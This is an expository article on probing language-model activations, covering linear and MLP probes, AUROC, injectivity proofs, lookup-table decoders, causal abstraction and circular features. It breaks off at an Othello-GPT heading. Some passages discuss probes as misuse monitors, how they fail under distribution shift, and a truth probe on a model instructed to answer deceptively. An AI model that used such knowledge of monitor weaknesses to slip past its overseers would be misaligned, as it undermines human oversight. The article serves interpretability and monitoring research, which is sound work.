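# Non-linear probes on transformer activations: perfect decoding in principle, and why it often fails out of distribution

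## What a probe is and what it is asked to show

A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained to predict some property of a text from a language model's internal activations, while the model itself stays frozen. The property might be a word's part of speech, the truth of a statement or the harmful intent behind a request. In *Probing Classifiers* (2021), Belinkov traces the method to two studies from 2015, which trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Researchers wanted to interpret a network's activations, which are long lists of unlabelled numbers, and probes let them do so with little compute. Probes are now also used for monitoring. Google runs them in public versions of its Gemini model to catch attempts at cyber misuse (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026).

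### From tokens to activations

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector of numbers for each token, and this vector starts off the residual stream at that token's position. The stream then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module brings in information from other positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network with one hidden layer, transforms each position on its own. Both add their output to the stream and overwrite nothing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer $\ell$, with normalisation left out, as

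$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

A probe usually takes as its input the activation at one position, the vector $h_\ell$. In models that generate text, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the final token's position can draw on the whole text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A sentence of eight tokens therefore yields 256 activations, or about a million numbers.

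### Training and scoring a probe

Anyone training a probe has to choose which token and layer to take activations from. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, ran 1,594 statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half true and half false, through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They saved the activation at the final full stop in every layer, then trained a separate probe for each layer on 1,116 labelled activations and kept 478 for testing. Other researchers choose one layer in advance. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, picked the layer where the activations for true and false statements are furthest apart relative to the spread within each group.

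A linear probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that the statement is true. For an activation of 4,096 dimensions it has 4,096 weights and one constant, 4,097 parameters in all. Geometrically, it measures how far the activation lies along the direction $w$ and divides the space with a flat boundary.

An MLP probe puts a hidden layer in between:

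$$p = \sigma\big(v \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(Ah + c) + b\big).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With $m$ hidden units, the matrix $A$ has $4{,}096m$ entries and $c$ and $v$ have $m$ each, so the probe has $4{,}098m + 1$ parameters, or 1,049,089 with 256 hidden units. Each unit makes a flat cut through the space, and the output layer combines the cuts into a boundary that can bend or close around a region.

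Both of these probes read a single vector. An attention probe takes in every position of the text and learns a further vector $q$ that decides how much each position counts:

$$\text{score} = \sum_j a_j\,(v \cdot h_j), \qquad a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_j)}{\sum_k \exp(q \cdot h_k)}.$$

Because the weights $a_j$ depend on the activations, the score is no longer a linear function of the activations. Kramár and colleagues apply several such heads at once to activations that have passed through a small MLP.

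Training adjusts the parameters to minimise the cross-entropy between the probe's probabilities and the labels $y_i$, which are 1 for true and 0 for false:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big].$$

A true statement that receives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one that receives 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes dominate the sum. A low loss on the training data proves very little, because in 4,096 dimensions a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,116 points under any labelling, even a random one. The held-out statements are therefore needed to test whether the probe has learned anything general.

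The usual score on held-out data is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1. In five of the six true-false pairs, the true statement scores higher, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0 means the probe separates the classes almost perfectly but the wrong way round.

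AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks examples, but a monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. The false positive rate is the share of negatives that the probe flags at that threshold, and the false negative rate is the share of positives that it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate. If 100 out of a million requests were attacks, a probe with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10% would catch 90 attacks and raise 9,999 false alarms. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues gave false positives the most weight when they set their thresholds.

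### Why most probes are linear

The main theoretical reason for using a linear probe is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. Projecting an activation onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activation shifts the model's behaviour to match. Word vectors gave an early sign of this, since "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". If the hypothesis is true of a concept, a linear probe is the right tool for it. The related idea of superposition is that a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions, in directions that overlap slightly.

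The strong form of the hypothesis covers every concept a network uses, while the weak form covers only some. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects many cases that support the weak form, including sentiment, truthfulness and the latitude and longitude of places. It also lists counterexamples that make the strong form look false, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The survey also found that a large share of the literature assumes the hypothesis to justify linear tools, without testing it. If a linear probe then fails, the concept may be missing, or the assumption may be wrong.

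A second reason concerns how much of the work the probe does by itself. Belinkov describes an experiment by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who gave probes a control task with random labels, which a probe can solve only by memorising. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Selectivity tended to be high for linear probes and low for non-linear ones, which suggests that some of the non-linear probes' accuracy came from memorised surface patterns. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues have argued, on the contrary, that estimating how much information an activation holds requires the most powerful probe available. The two camps disagree partly because they want the probe to establish different things.

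### Four claims that a probe score might support

The sentence "the model represents truth" can mean at least four things:

1. The information is present: some function of the activation, however complicated, gives the right label.
2. A given class of probe can extract it: among all linear probes, say, at least one gives the right label.
3. Training finds such a probe from the labelled examples at hand.
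4. The model itself uses the information in producing its output.

Presence is the easiest of these to show. A theorem about transformers shows that different inputs almost always produce different activations, so anything that can be determined from the text can, in principle, be determined from the activation. This is true even of an untrained network. Yet when Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals, the probes reached AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.58. With the real weights, all four reached 1.0. A function that gives the right labels exists for both networks, but the probes came close to it only where the model's own training had already made the labels easy to extract.

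High accuracy on held-out data is evidence that training has found a working probe, at least for data from that source. If it has, then a working probe exists in that class and the activations contain the information. Low accuracy does not prove that the information is absent, because it may come from too few examples, the wrong layer or too simple a probe. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore treats a negative result as weak evidence of absence.

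Even a high score needs a baseline, because a probe learns to predict the label, which may be predictable from something other than the concept. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes comparing every score with a floor, which is how well simple features of the input already predict the label, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input could predict it. Garg re-examined four influential studies that reported internal representations of geographic location, Othello board positions, truth, and user attributes such as age or gender. Some of the claims held up against a floor computed from the text alone, but the text largely explained others.

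A probe's test accuracy doesn't show whether the model itself uses the information. To find out, researchers have to intervene. One method, amnesic probing, deletes the probe's direction from the activation, replacing $h$ with $h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$, and checks whether the model's output changes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested individual features instead. They studied a linear truth probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was under instructions to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features, and ranked the features both by the weight the probe gives them and by how strongly the model's True/False answer responds to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both flipped 13% of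 the model's answers, and deleting 54 such features flipped 27%. Deleting 16 features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and deleting 16 random ones flipped 1%. Much of what this probe read therefore had only a small effect on the model's answers.

Activations can also affect a model's output when a probe can't decode much from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping in activations from another image changed the models' predictions, even though probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the activations at the objects' positions, but the same swap no longer changed the prediction.

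Someone explaining how a model reasons needs to show that the model uses the information a probe decodes. A misuse monitor does not need this, since a reliable correlate of harmful intent is enough to raise an alarm. But the correlate must also stay reliable on requests that the monitor's designers did not collect.

### Testing on familiar and unfamiliar data

In-distribution testing uses data from the same source as the training data, like the 478 city statements that Poulis and colleagues held back. Out-of-distribution (OOD) testing uses data from a different source, and researchers loosely call small differences near shifts and large ones far shifts. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) compares five settings, ordered from nearest to farthest, for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. The training data comes from the test dataset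 itself in the first setting, a mixture of other datasets in a later one, and a single dataset from a different task in the last. For one MLP probe on Llama-3.1-8B, tested on short answers, the scores in order were 0.63, 0.46, 0.26, 0.35 and 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores fall overall but not at every step, so "near" and "far", which describe how a test was built, are at best a rough guide to how badly a probe will do on it.

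Negation is a small distribution shift for a truth probe, because the facts are of the same kind and the wording barely changes. Poulis and colleagues trained linear probes on the plain city statements and tested them on sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on held-out plain statements. On the negated ones, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, classifying true statements as false and false ones as true. A probe that detected whether the city and country belong together, but ignored the "not", would produce this result. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of statement well, but no in-distribution test could have distinguished them from the probes that failed on negation.

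A model's own answers are further from the probe's training data, because they don't follow a template and the mistakes are the model's own. Bao and colleagues trained a linear probe on short statements about cities and five other topics, including negated statements, and applied it to answers that Llama-3.1-8B had generated to trivia questions. Of all the answers, 55.29% were correct. The probe accepted 80.26% of the answers as true, and 64.06% of those were correct. Bao and colleagues take this gain of almost nine points as a sign that probes can filter out false answers. But the same percentages imply that the probe rejected about 7% of the correct answers and accepted about 65% of the wrong ones.

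## Why a perfect decoder almost always exists

The transformers behind current chatbots lose no information about their input when computing an activation, so for any label that the text determines, some function of the activation gives the label correctly every time. Even when a truth probe accepts most of a model's wrong answers, the activations almost certainly contain the information needed to tell them from right ones, provided the text determines which are right. But the same argument works for any labelling, including one assigned by coin toss, so we learn very little about the model from it.

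### The injectivity theorem

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that decoder-only transformers, the kind that generates text, are almost always injective, meaning that they send different inputs to different outputs. This holds even though several parts of a transformer are not injective on their own. For example, normalisation turns a vector and its double into almost the same vector, and attention averages over many positions.

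The theorem concerns prompts, meaning sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary and up to a finite length. Write $r(s;\theta)$ for the final-layer activation at the last token of prompt $s$, in a model with parameters $\theta$. Suppose that random initialisation draws the parameters from a distribution with a density, as the usual Gaussian and uniform schemes do, and that gradient descent then runs for $T$ steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. With probability one,

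$$s \neq s' \;\Longrightarrow\; r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T).$$

The proof first shows that the activation is a real-analytic function of the parameters, meaning that around every point it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so are sums, products and compositions of real-analytic functions, and quotients whose denominator is never zero. A transformer is built from real-analytic pieces: matrix products, the softmax in attention, the inverse square root in normalisation (where a small added constant keeps the argument above zero) and a smooth activation function such as GELU in the MLPs.

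Now fix two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their activations,

$$D(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2,$$

which is zero exactly where the two collide. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which is a set without volume, like a curve in a plane. Imagine a model with a single parameter whose activation is $\theta^2$ for one prompt and $3\theta - 2$ for the other. The prompts collide when $\theta^2 - 3\theta + 2 = 0$, that is, at $\theta = 1$ and $\theta = 2$, and a random draw from a Gaussian has probability zero of landing on either.

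One parameter setting that gives the two prompts different activations is enough to show that $D$ is not zero everywhere. If the prompts differ at the last token, Nikolaou and colleagues switch off the layers, so that the activation is that token's embedding plus a vector for its position. If the prompts differ only earlier, they set one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first mismatch and copies the token from that position. Each pair of prompts therefore shares an activation only on a set of parameters with zero volume. There are finitely many prompts and so finitely many pairs, and a finite union of such sets also has zero volume.

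Gradient descent keeps the probability of landing in the collision set at zero. One step is the map $\theta \mapsto \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, which is again real-analytic. This map can flatten a region with volume into a set without volume only where its Jacobian determinant, the factor by which it locally stretches volume, is zero. That determinant is itself real-analytic and not zero everywhere, so it vanishes only on a set of measure zero. If the initial parameters are drawn from a distribution with a density, their distribution therefore still has a density after any finite number of steps, whichever training examples each step uses.

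Someone can still deliberately build a model with collisions, for example by giving two vocabulary items the same embedding. Swapping one item for the other in the input then leaves the activations unchanged.

The theorem as stated covers the last layer, but probes often read a middle one. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, proved a version for each layer separately: either some pair of prompts has the same activation at that layer for every choice of parameters, or almost all parameters give different prompts different activations. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, showed that different prompts also almost surely give different output distributions.

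### Looking for collisions, and recovering the prompt

Real models run on finite-precision hardware, which could produce collisions. To check, Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a large mixed corpus and Python code, and compared the last-token activations of all 5 billion or so pairs. They counted any distance below $10^{-6}$ as a collision and found none in any layer of any model they tried. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle one and 0.620 in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs. They found no collisions in this test either, which they ran on GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B.

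These searches support the theorem but could not replace it, because they can cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{51}$ possible prompts of ten tokens.

Injectivity means that each activation belongs to only one prompt, so in principle the prompt can be worked out from a single activation. The same group wrote an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt but needs more information, namely the model itself and the activations at every position of one layer. SIPIT works from left to right. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c and the prompt is "a b". The activation at position 1 depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs the model on each candidate and keeps the one whose activation matches. It then holds "a" fixed, tries "a a", "a b" and "a c", and compares the activations at position 2. For a prompt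 of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of size $|V|$, this takes at most $T|V|$ trials, whereas a blind search over whole prompts could take $|V|^T$. SIPIT uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations on 100 prompts of 20 tokens, 10 of them random strings, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour. SIPIT can still recover the tokens from noisy activations if the noise at each position is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

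In an independent attempt, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, also used GPT-2's activations at every position, but searched for a continuous vector and converted it to a token only at the end. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with 2,000 candidate tokens per position, and 97.5% with 10,000 candidates and a longer search. Most errors were on common function words, whose embeddings lie close together. The published SIPIT code, which checks real tokens throughout the search, correctly recovered all 100 of their comparison prompts.

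A probe on the last token receives only one vector, whereas SIPIT uses the vectors at every position. The theorem guarantees that the last token's vector identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work the problem of recovering the prompt from it efficiently. Even with every position available, SIPIT works by repeatedly running the language model on candidate texts, which an ordinary probe cannot do.

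### A decoder for every labelling

Let $g$ be any function that assigns a label $g(s)$ to each prompt $s$, and leave $\theta$ out of the notation. Because $r$ is injective, it has an inverse $r^{-1}$, which takes each activation that occurs back to its prompt. Define the decoder as

$$f = g \circ r^{-1}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad f(r(s)) = g\big(r^{-1}(r(s))\big) = g(s) \text{ for every } s.$$

The decoder identifies the prompt that produced an activation vector and looks up that prompt's label. It makes no errors on these vectors, but it can return anything on vectors that no prompt produces.

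An MLP probe with one hidden layer can compute such a function, if it is large enough. Take $N$ prompts and choose a direction $w$ along which all their activations have different projections. Each pair of prompts rules out only the directions at right angles to $r(s) - r(s')$, and finitely many such planes cannot fill the space, so almost any direction will do. Number the prompts in the order of their projections $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_N$, and let $u_i$ be 10 if prompt $i$ has label 1 and $-10$ if it has label 0. Then

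$$F(h) = u_1 + \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} c_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h - t_i)$$

is a zigzag line that can change slope at each $t_i$. Choosing $c_1$, then $c_2$ and so on makes it pass through every $u_i$ in turn, and the sigmoid converts the result into a probability above 0.9999 or below 0.0001, as the label requires. The probe has $N - 1$ hidden units. To cover all ten-token prompts for Llama-3.1-8B it would need about $10^{51}$ of them, and it would amount to a lookup table with one entry per prompt.

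This construction does not depend on what $g$ means. If $g$ came from tossing a coin for each prompt, the same steps would give a perfect decoder for the coin tosses.

A perfect decoder almost always exists even for facts that the model has never encountered. If a model has learned only the first few hundred digits of π, some function of its activations still gives the truth of "Digit $n$ of π is even" for every $n$ up to a trillion, because the function only has to recover $n$ and look up the digit in a table. The digits come from the decoder rather than the activation, so an untrained network has such a decoder too.

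Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not why a probe fails. This is correct for labels that the text determines. But nearly every transformer's activations contain the information for every such label, so we learn little from the fact that it is present.

### The same result from information theory

Researchers had reached a similar conclusion five years earlier by another route. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed that a probe should estimate the mutual information between a label $T$ and a representation $R$:

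$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the representation, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A probe's average cross-entropy cannot fall below $H(T \mid R)$, and the excess measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. A more accurate probe therefore gives a better estimate of $H(T \mid R)$, which is the paper's argument for using the most powerful probe available.

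They studied BERT, an older transformer from Google that reads a sentence in both directions at once. Their main assumption was that different sentences never produce the same activation. They argued informally that a coincidence would be infinitely unlikely, because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors. Nikolaou's group later proved this for decoder-only models, including trained ones.

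Given the assumption, the rest takes one line. Let $S$ be the sentence and $R = r(S)$ the full set of its activations. Processing data can lose information about $T$ but cannot add any, so

$$I(T;S) \;\ge\; I(T;R) \;\ge\; I(T;r^{-1}(R)) \;=\; I(T;S).$$

The chain of inequalities starts and ends with the same quantity, so all the quantities in it are equal. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues infer that researchers would learn about the language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representation.

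Their experiments show how far a trained probe can be from a perfect one. They trained MLPs to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, from BERT's activations and from fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. They assume that a BERT activation identifies the word, so it must be at least as informative as the word's fixed vector. In Turkish, however, the estimated information was lower for BERT by 4.2% of the total uncertainty about the label, and it was higher for BERT in only five of the eleven languages, even though they trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. The lower estimates for BERT must be errors, which arise because a finite training set did not let the probe approach the function that the theory guarantees.

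The paper recommends studying how easily a probe can extract information, rather than whether the information is present, but it does not propose a measure of ease. Later work on usable information addressed how to measure it.

### Where the guarantee stops

All of these proofs treat activations as vectors of real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, usually 16. An activation of 4,096 numbers therefore takes up 65,536 bits, while specifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17. At 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than activations the format can represent, so some prompts must share an activation. These collisions are probably too rare for any sampling experiment to find, but they mean that no decoder can recover every prompt of that length.

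Coarse rounding can make different activations coincide. If $m$ is the smallest distance between any two activations in a set, moving each of them by less than $m/2$ cannot make two coincide. von Strauss applies this to rounding with a step size of $\delta$, which moves a $d$-dimensional vector by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$. Such rounding cannot cause a collision when $\delta < m/\sqrt{d}$. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, $\sqrt{d}$ is 64. In tests on a sample drawn from 100,000 texts, no activations collided at the model's normal precision or after each coordinate was rounded to 8 bits. At 4 bits, where the steps are 17 times as wide, 1,713 pairs collided, mostly in the deeper layers. Rounding the model's weights is less destructive than rounding its activations, because the activations can still take many values. Nikolaou and colleagues reduced the weights of the base model, Llama-3.1-8B,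 to 4 bits and found no collisions.

Some common training practices also fall outside the proofs. Von Strauss extends the argument to Adam, a standard optimiser, but only for smooth updates with exact real numbers. Clipping large gradients and training in low precision can both break the condition that a training step must not collapse a region of parameter space to zero volume. The proofs also exclude networks with ReLU activation functions, which are not real-analytic. No one has shown that these exceptions cause collisions in practice, and the searches described above used ordinary pretrained models.

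Two activations can also be distinct but too close together for a decoder to be very useful. Suppose two prompts with opposite labels lie 0.001 apart, like the closest pair in Llama's first layer. To assign one a probability of 0.1 and the other 0.9, the probe's score before the sigmoid has to change by 4.4 over that distance, which requires a slope of about 4,400. Moving the activation by 0.001 could then reverse the answer. At normal precision, such close pairs seem to occur only in the early layers. Longer prompts can also bring activations closer together, though the effect is milder. Von Strauss found that, among the pairs hardest to tell apart, each changed token moved the activation less as prompts grew longer.

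The remaining limits come from the labels. Suppose 70% of annotators call "Well, that went brilliantly" sarcastic and 30% do not. A decoder has to give one answer for that text, so it can match at most 70% of the labels. The information-theoretic version still holds in this case, because the activation is as informative about the label as the text is and leaves the same uncertainty.

Other labels depend on information that isn't in the prompt. Two people may send the same question about disabling a car alarm, one because of a lost key and the other to steal the car. The model receives the same tokens and computes the same activation, so no probe can tell the two people apart. A misuse monitor that reads activations can detect requests that look harmful, but it can't distinguish the intentions behind identical requests. For the same reason, an activation from the middle of a text cannot determine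 a label that depends on how the text continues.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

Researchers can intervene on activations to test whether the model uses what a decoder reads from them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test also becomes uninformative if researchers may use any function to pick out the part of the activation to change.

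The test belongs to a framework called causal abstraction. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm that would solve a task and asks whether the network implements it. One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". Their candidate algorithm has a single internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second, and it answers with the other name. An interchange intervention checks for that variable as follows:

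1. Run the network on a base sentence and a source sentence, and save the activations of both at a chosen layer.
2. Apply an invertible function $\phi$, the alignment map, to both activations. The hypothesis is that certain coordinates of $\phi(h)$ hold the variable.
3. Replace those coordinates in the base sentence with the ones from the source sentence, apply $\phi^{-1}$, and let the network finish its run.
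4. Check whether the network's answer matches the algorithm's answer after the same swap. If the source sentence has the giver named first, the answer above should change from "Juana" to "Kristi".

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that match. Gradient descent trains $\phi$ to maximize this accuracy. Most researchers restrict $\phi$ to linear maps, though the definition of causal abstraction does not require this.

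The theorem of Sutter and colleagues states that, without any restriction, there is an alignment map that gives a perfect match between any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer is injective on the inputs.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that makes the network give that answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's variables in the right order.
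- The network solves the task.

In the construction, $\phi$ stores the identity of the whole input in every coordinate separately. This is possible because only countably many activations ever occur in normal runs, while a single coordinate can take uncountably many values. Every coordinate then encodes the value of every variable. When an intervention mixes coordinates from two sentences, it produces a combination that no normal run produces, so $\phi^{-1}$ can send that combination to an unused activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The map therefore carries out the algorithm itself, using the lookup-table decoder and a second table for writing the answer back into the network.

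The existence of such maps matters more because they can be learned in practice. The paper's experiments trained reversible neural networks as alignment maps for the names task, on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% even on randomly initialised models, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The 410-million-parameter model starts to solve it only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every stage of training tested. The test therefore did not distinguish the model before it acquired the ability from the model afterwards. If every network passes for every algorithm, passing is no evidence that a particular network runs a particular algorithm.

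The maps researchers can train do have limits. In another experiment, small networks were given two pairs of vectors and had to judge whether the vectors matched in both pairs or in neither. For one candidate algorithm, which merely copies the first vector, the non-linear map scored around 50% on the trained network, which is chance. Sutter and colleagues checked 1.28 million inputs and found no two that produced the same activations, so the information had not disappeared. A map trained on only 1,000 examples fitted them with over 99% accuracy, but with 1.28 million examples it did not get above 55% even on its own training data. They think it lacked the capacity to represent the function in the proof. As with a probe, a low score can therefore mean either that the information is missing or that the map failed to learn how to extract it.

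The dilemma is how far to restrict $\phi$. Allowing only linear maps assumes in advance how the network encodes the variable, so a variable encoded in some other way will go unnoticed. Allowing any map makes success uninformative, and no principle determines how much restriction between these extremes is right. In the names task, the linear maps' scores followed the model's actual ability fairly closely during training. The researchers find this suggestive but say they cannot turn the intuition into an argument, and the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model on the task.

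It is also unclear whether linearity is the right restriction. Neuroscientists use linear regression to compare brains and models, but they disagree over whether linear maps are too permissive or too strict (*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, 2025).

 

Newer evidence points towards "too permissive". *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even some linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable the researcher is looking for. More expressive maps make this likelier. In one of the paper's examples, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

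Testing on ordinary held-out data did not reveal the problem either. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, with no guarantee that it works on new inputs, but they report that the maps they trained generalised to unseen test sentences from the same source as the training sentences. When they trained on one set of names and tested on an entirely different set, the learned map had low interchange-intervention accuracy.

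## What non-linear probes can read that linear ones cannot

A lookup table with one entry per prompt can decode any labelling of the prompts. A much smaller non-linear probe, with only two or three hidden units, can read some concepts from the activation that a linear probe cannot, however much training data the linear probe has.

### Products of two features

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, each equal to 1 or −1, and the concept is present when they agree. The label is then the sign of the product $ab$, which is "exclusive or" (XOR) with its outputs swapped. A linear probe computes $w_1a + w_2b + c$. To be right every time, it would have to give positive scores to $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, whose scores add up to $2c$, and negative scores to $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, whose scores also add up to $2c$. Since $2c$ cannot be both positive and negative, the probe gets at least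 one of the four cases wrong. If the cases are equally common, its accuracy cannot exceed 75%. Its AUROC is always 0.5, because the two scores in each class are symmetric about $c$.

The product itself classifies all four cases correctly. An MLP probe can compute it with two hidden units, since for these values

$$ab = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b) - 1,$$

and polynomial probes include such products from the start.

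The product rule works only while both features are centred on zero. Suppose that in new data something else in the text adds 2 to the second coordinate, while the concept still depends on the original $b$. The probe now computes $a(b+2) = ab + 2a$:

| $a$ | Original $b$ | Concept $ab$ | Probe's score before the shift | Probe's score after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
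| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

After the shift, the score has the same sign as $a$, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Moving the threshold raises it to 75% at most. The information is still there, because subtracting 2 from the second coordinate would restore 100% accuracy, but the probe cannot make this correction on its own.

The same shift would do less damage to a linear probe that reads $b$ alone. All its scores would rise by 2, but their ranking would stay the same, so a new threshold would fully restore its accuracy. The product probe multiplies the shift by $a$, which mixes an unrelated feature into its score.

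### Circles and distances

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for concepts that need more than one dimension. They call a two-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into two statistically independent coordinates, or into two parts that never occur together. A circle is irreducible because knowing a point's horizontal position leaves only two possible vertical ones. They clustered the directions that sparse autoencoders had learned from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and found clusters in which the days of the week and the months lay in calendar order around a circle. Their interventions on these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use them for calendar arithmetic, such as adding days to a weekday.

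If the days of the week lie on a circle, with day $i$ at angle $2\pi i/7$, a straight line can separate any single day, or any run of neighbouring days, from the rest. A linear probe in this plane can therefore detect Monday or the weekend. It cannot separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days, and no single direction puts all seven in calendar order. Reading the position in the week requires the angle, which is a non-linear function of the two coordinates. Engels and colleagues therefore call such features linear in that they lie in a flat plane, but non-linear in that they do not lie along one line.

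If the model represents weekdays as a smooth circle, the points between two days might represent times such as Monday evening. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and found little support for it. Naming a clock time rotated a weekday's activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases that don't mention a time, such as "very rainy", rotated it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

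In Gupta and colleagues' test on web text, activations for the same weekday were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, mostly because the preceding text moved all seven days together. Subtracting this shared movement reduced the scatter to 0.23. A probe that reads the angle has to measure it from a fixed centre, so moving the circle by 0.65 of its radius can change the measured angle by up to 40 degrees, which is enough to give the wrong day. Adding 2 to $b$ caused the same problem for the product.

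A network can also store a concept as distance from zero along an axis. One small text classifier, used as a puzzle for interpretability students, detects eight properties of a sentence, including whether it mentions food or a country. In one of its layers, linear probes read seven of the properties with an AUROC of at least 0.995. For "country", the linear probe scored 0.49 and an MLP probe 0.99. The network stores food and country on the same axis. A positive projection onto it means the sentence mentions food, and a projection close to zero on either side means it mentions a country. A linear probe can set only one threshold on the axis, but detecting "country" requires one on each side of zero. The square of the projection predicts "country" with an AUROC of 0.98. The two labels are independent in the data, so the network isn't just exploiting a correlation between them.

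Training can push a concept into such a format. A second version of the classifier was penalized during training whenever a linear probe could read "country" from a certain layer. The network learned to split the country sentences into two clusters, with the other sentences in between. The linear probe's AUROC was then 0.52, and the MLP probe's was 0.97.

### Othello-GPT

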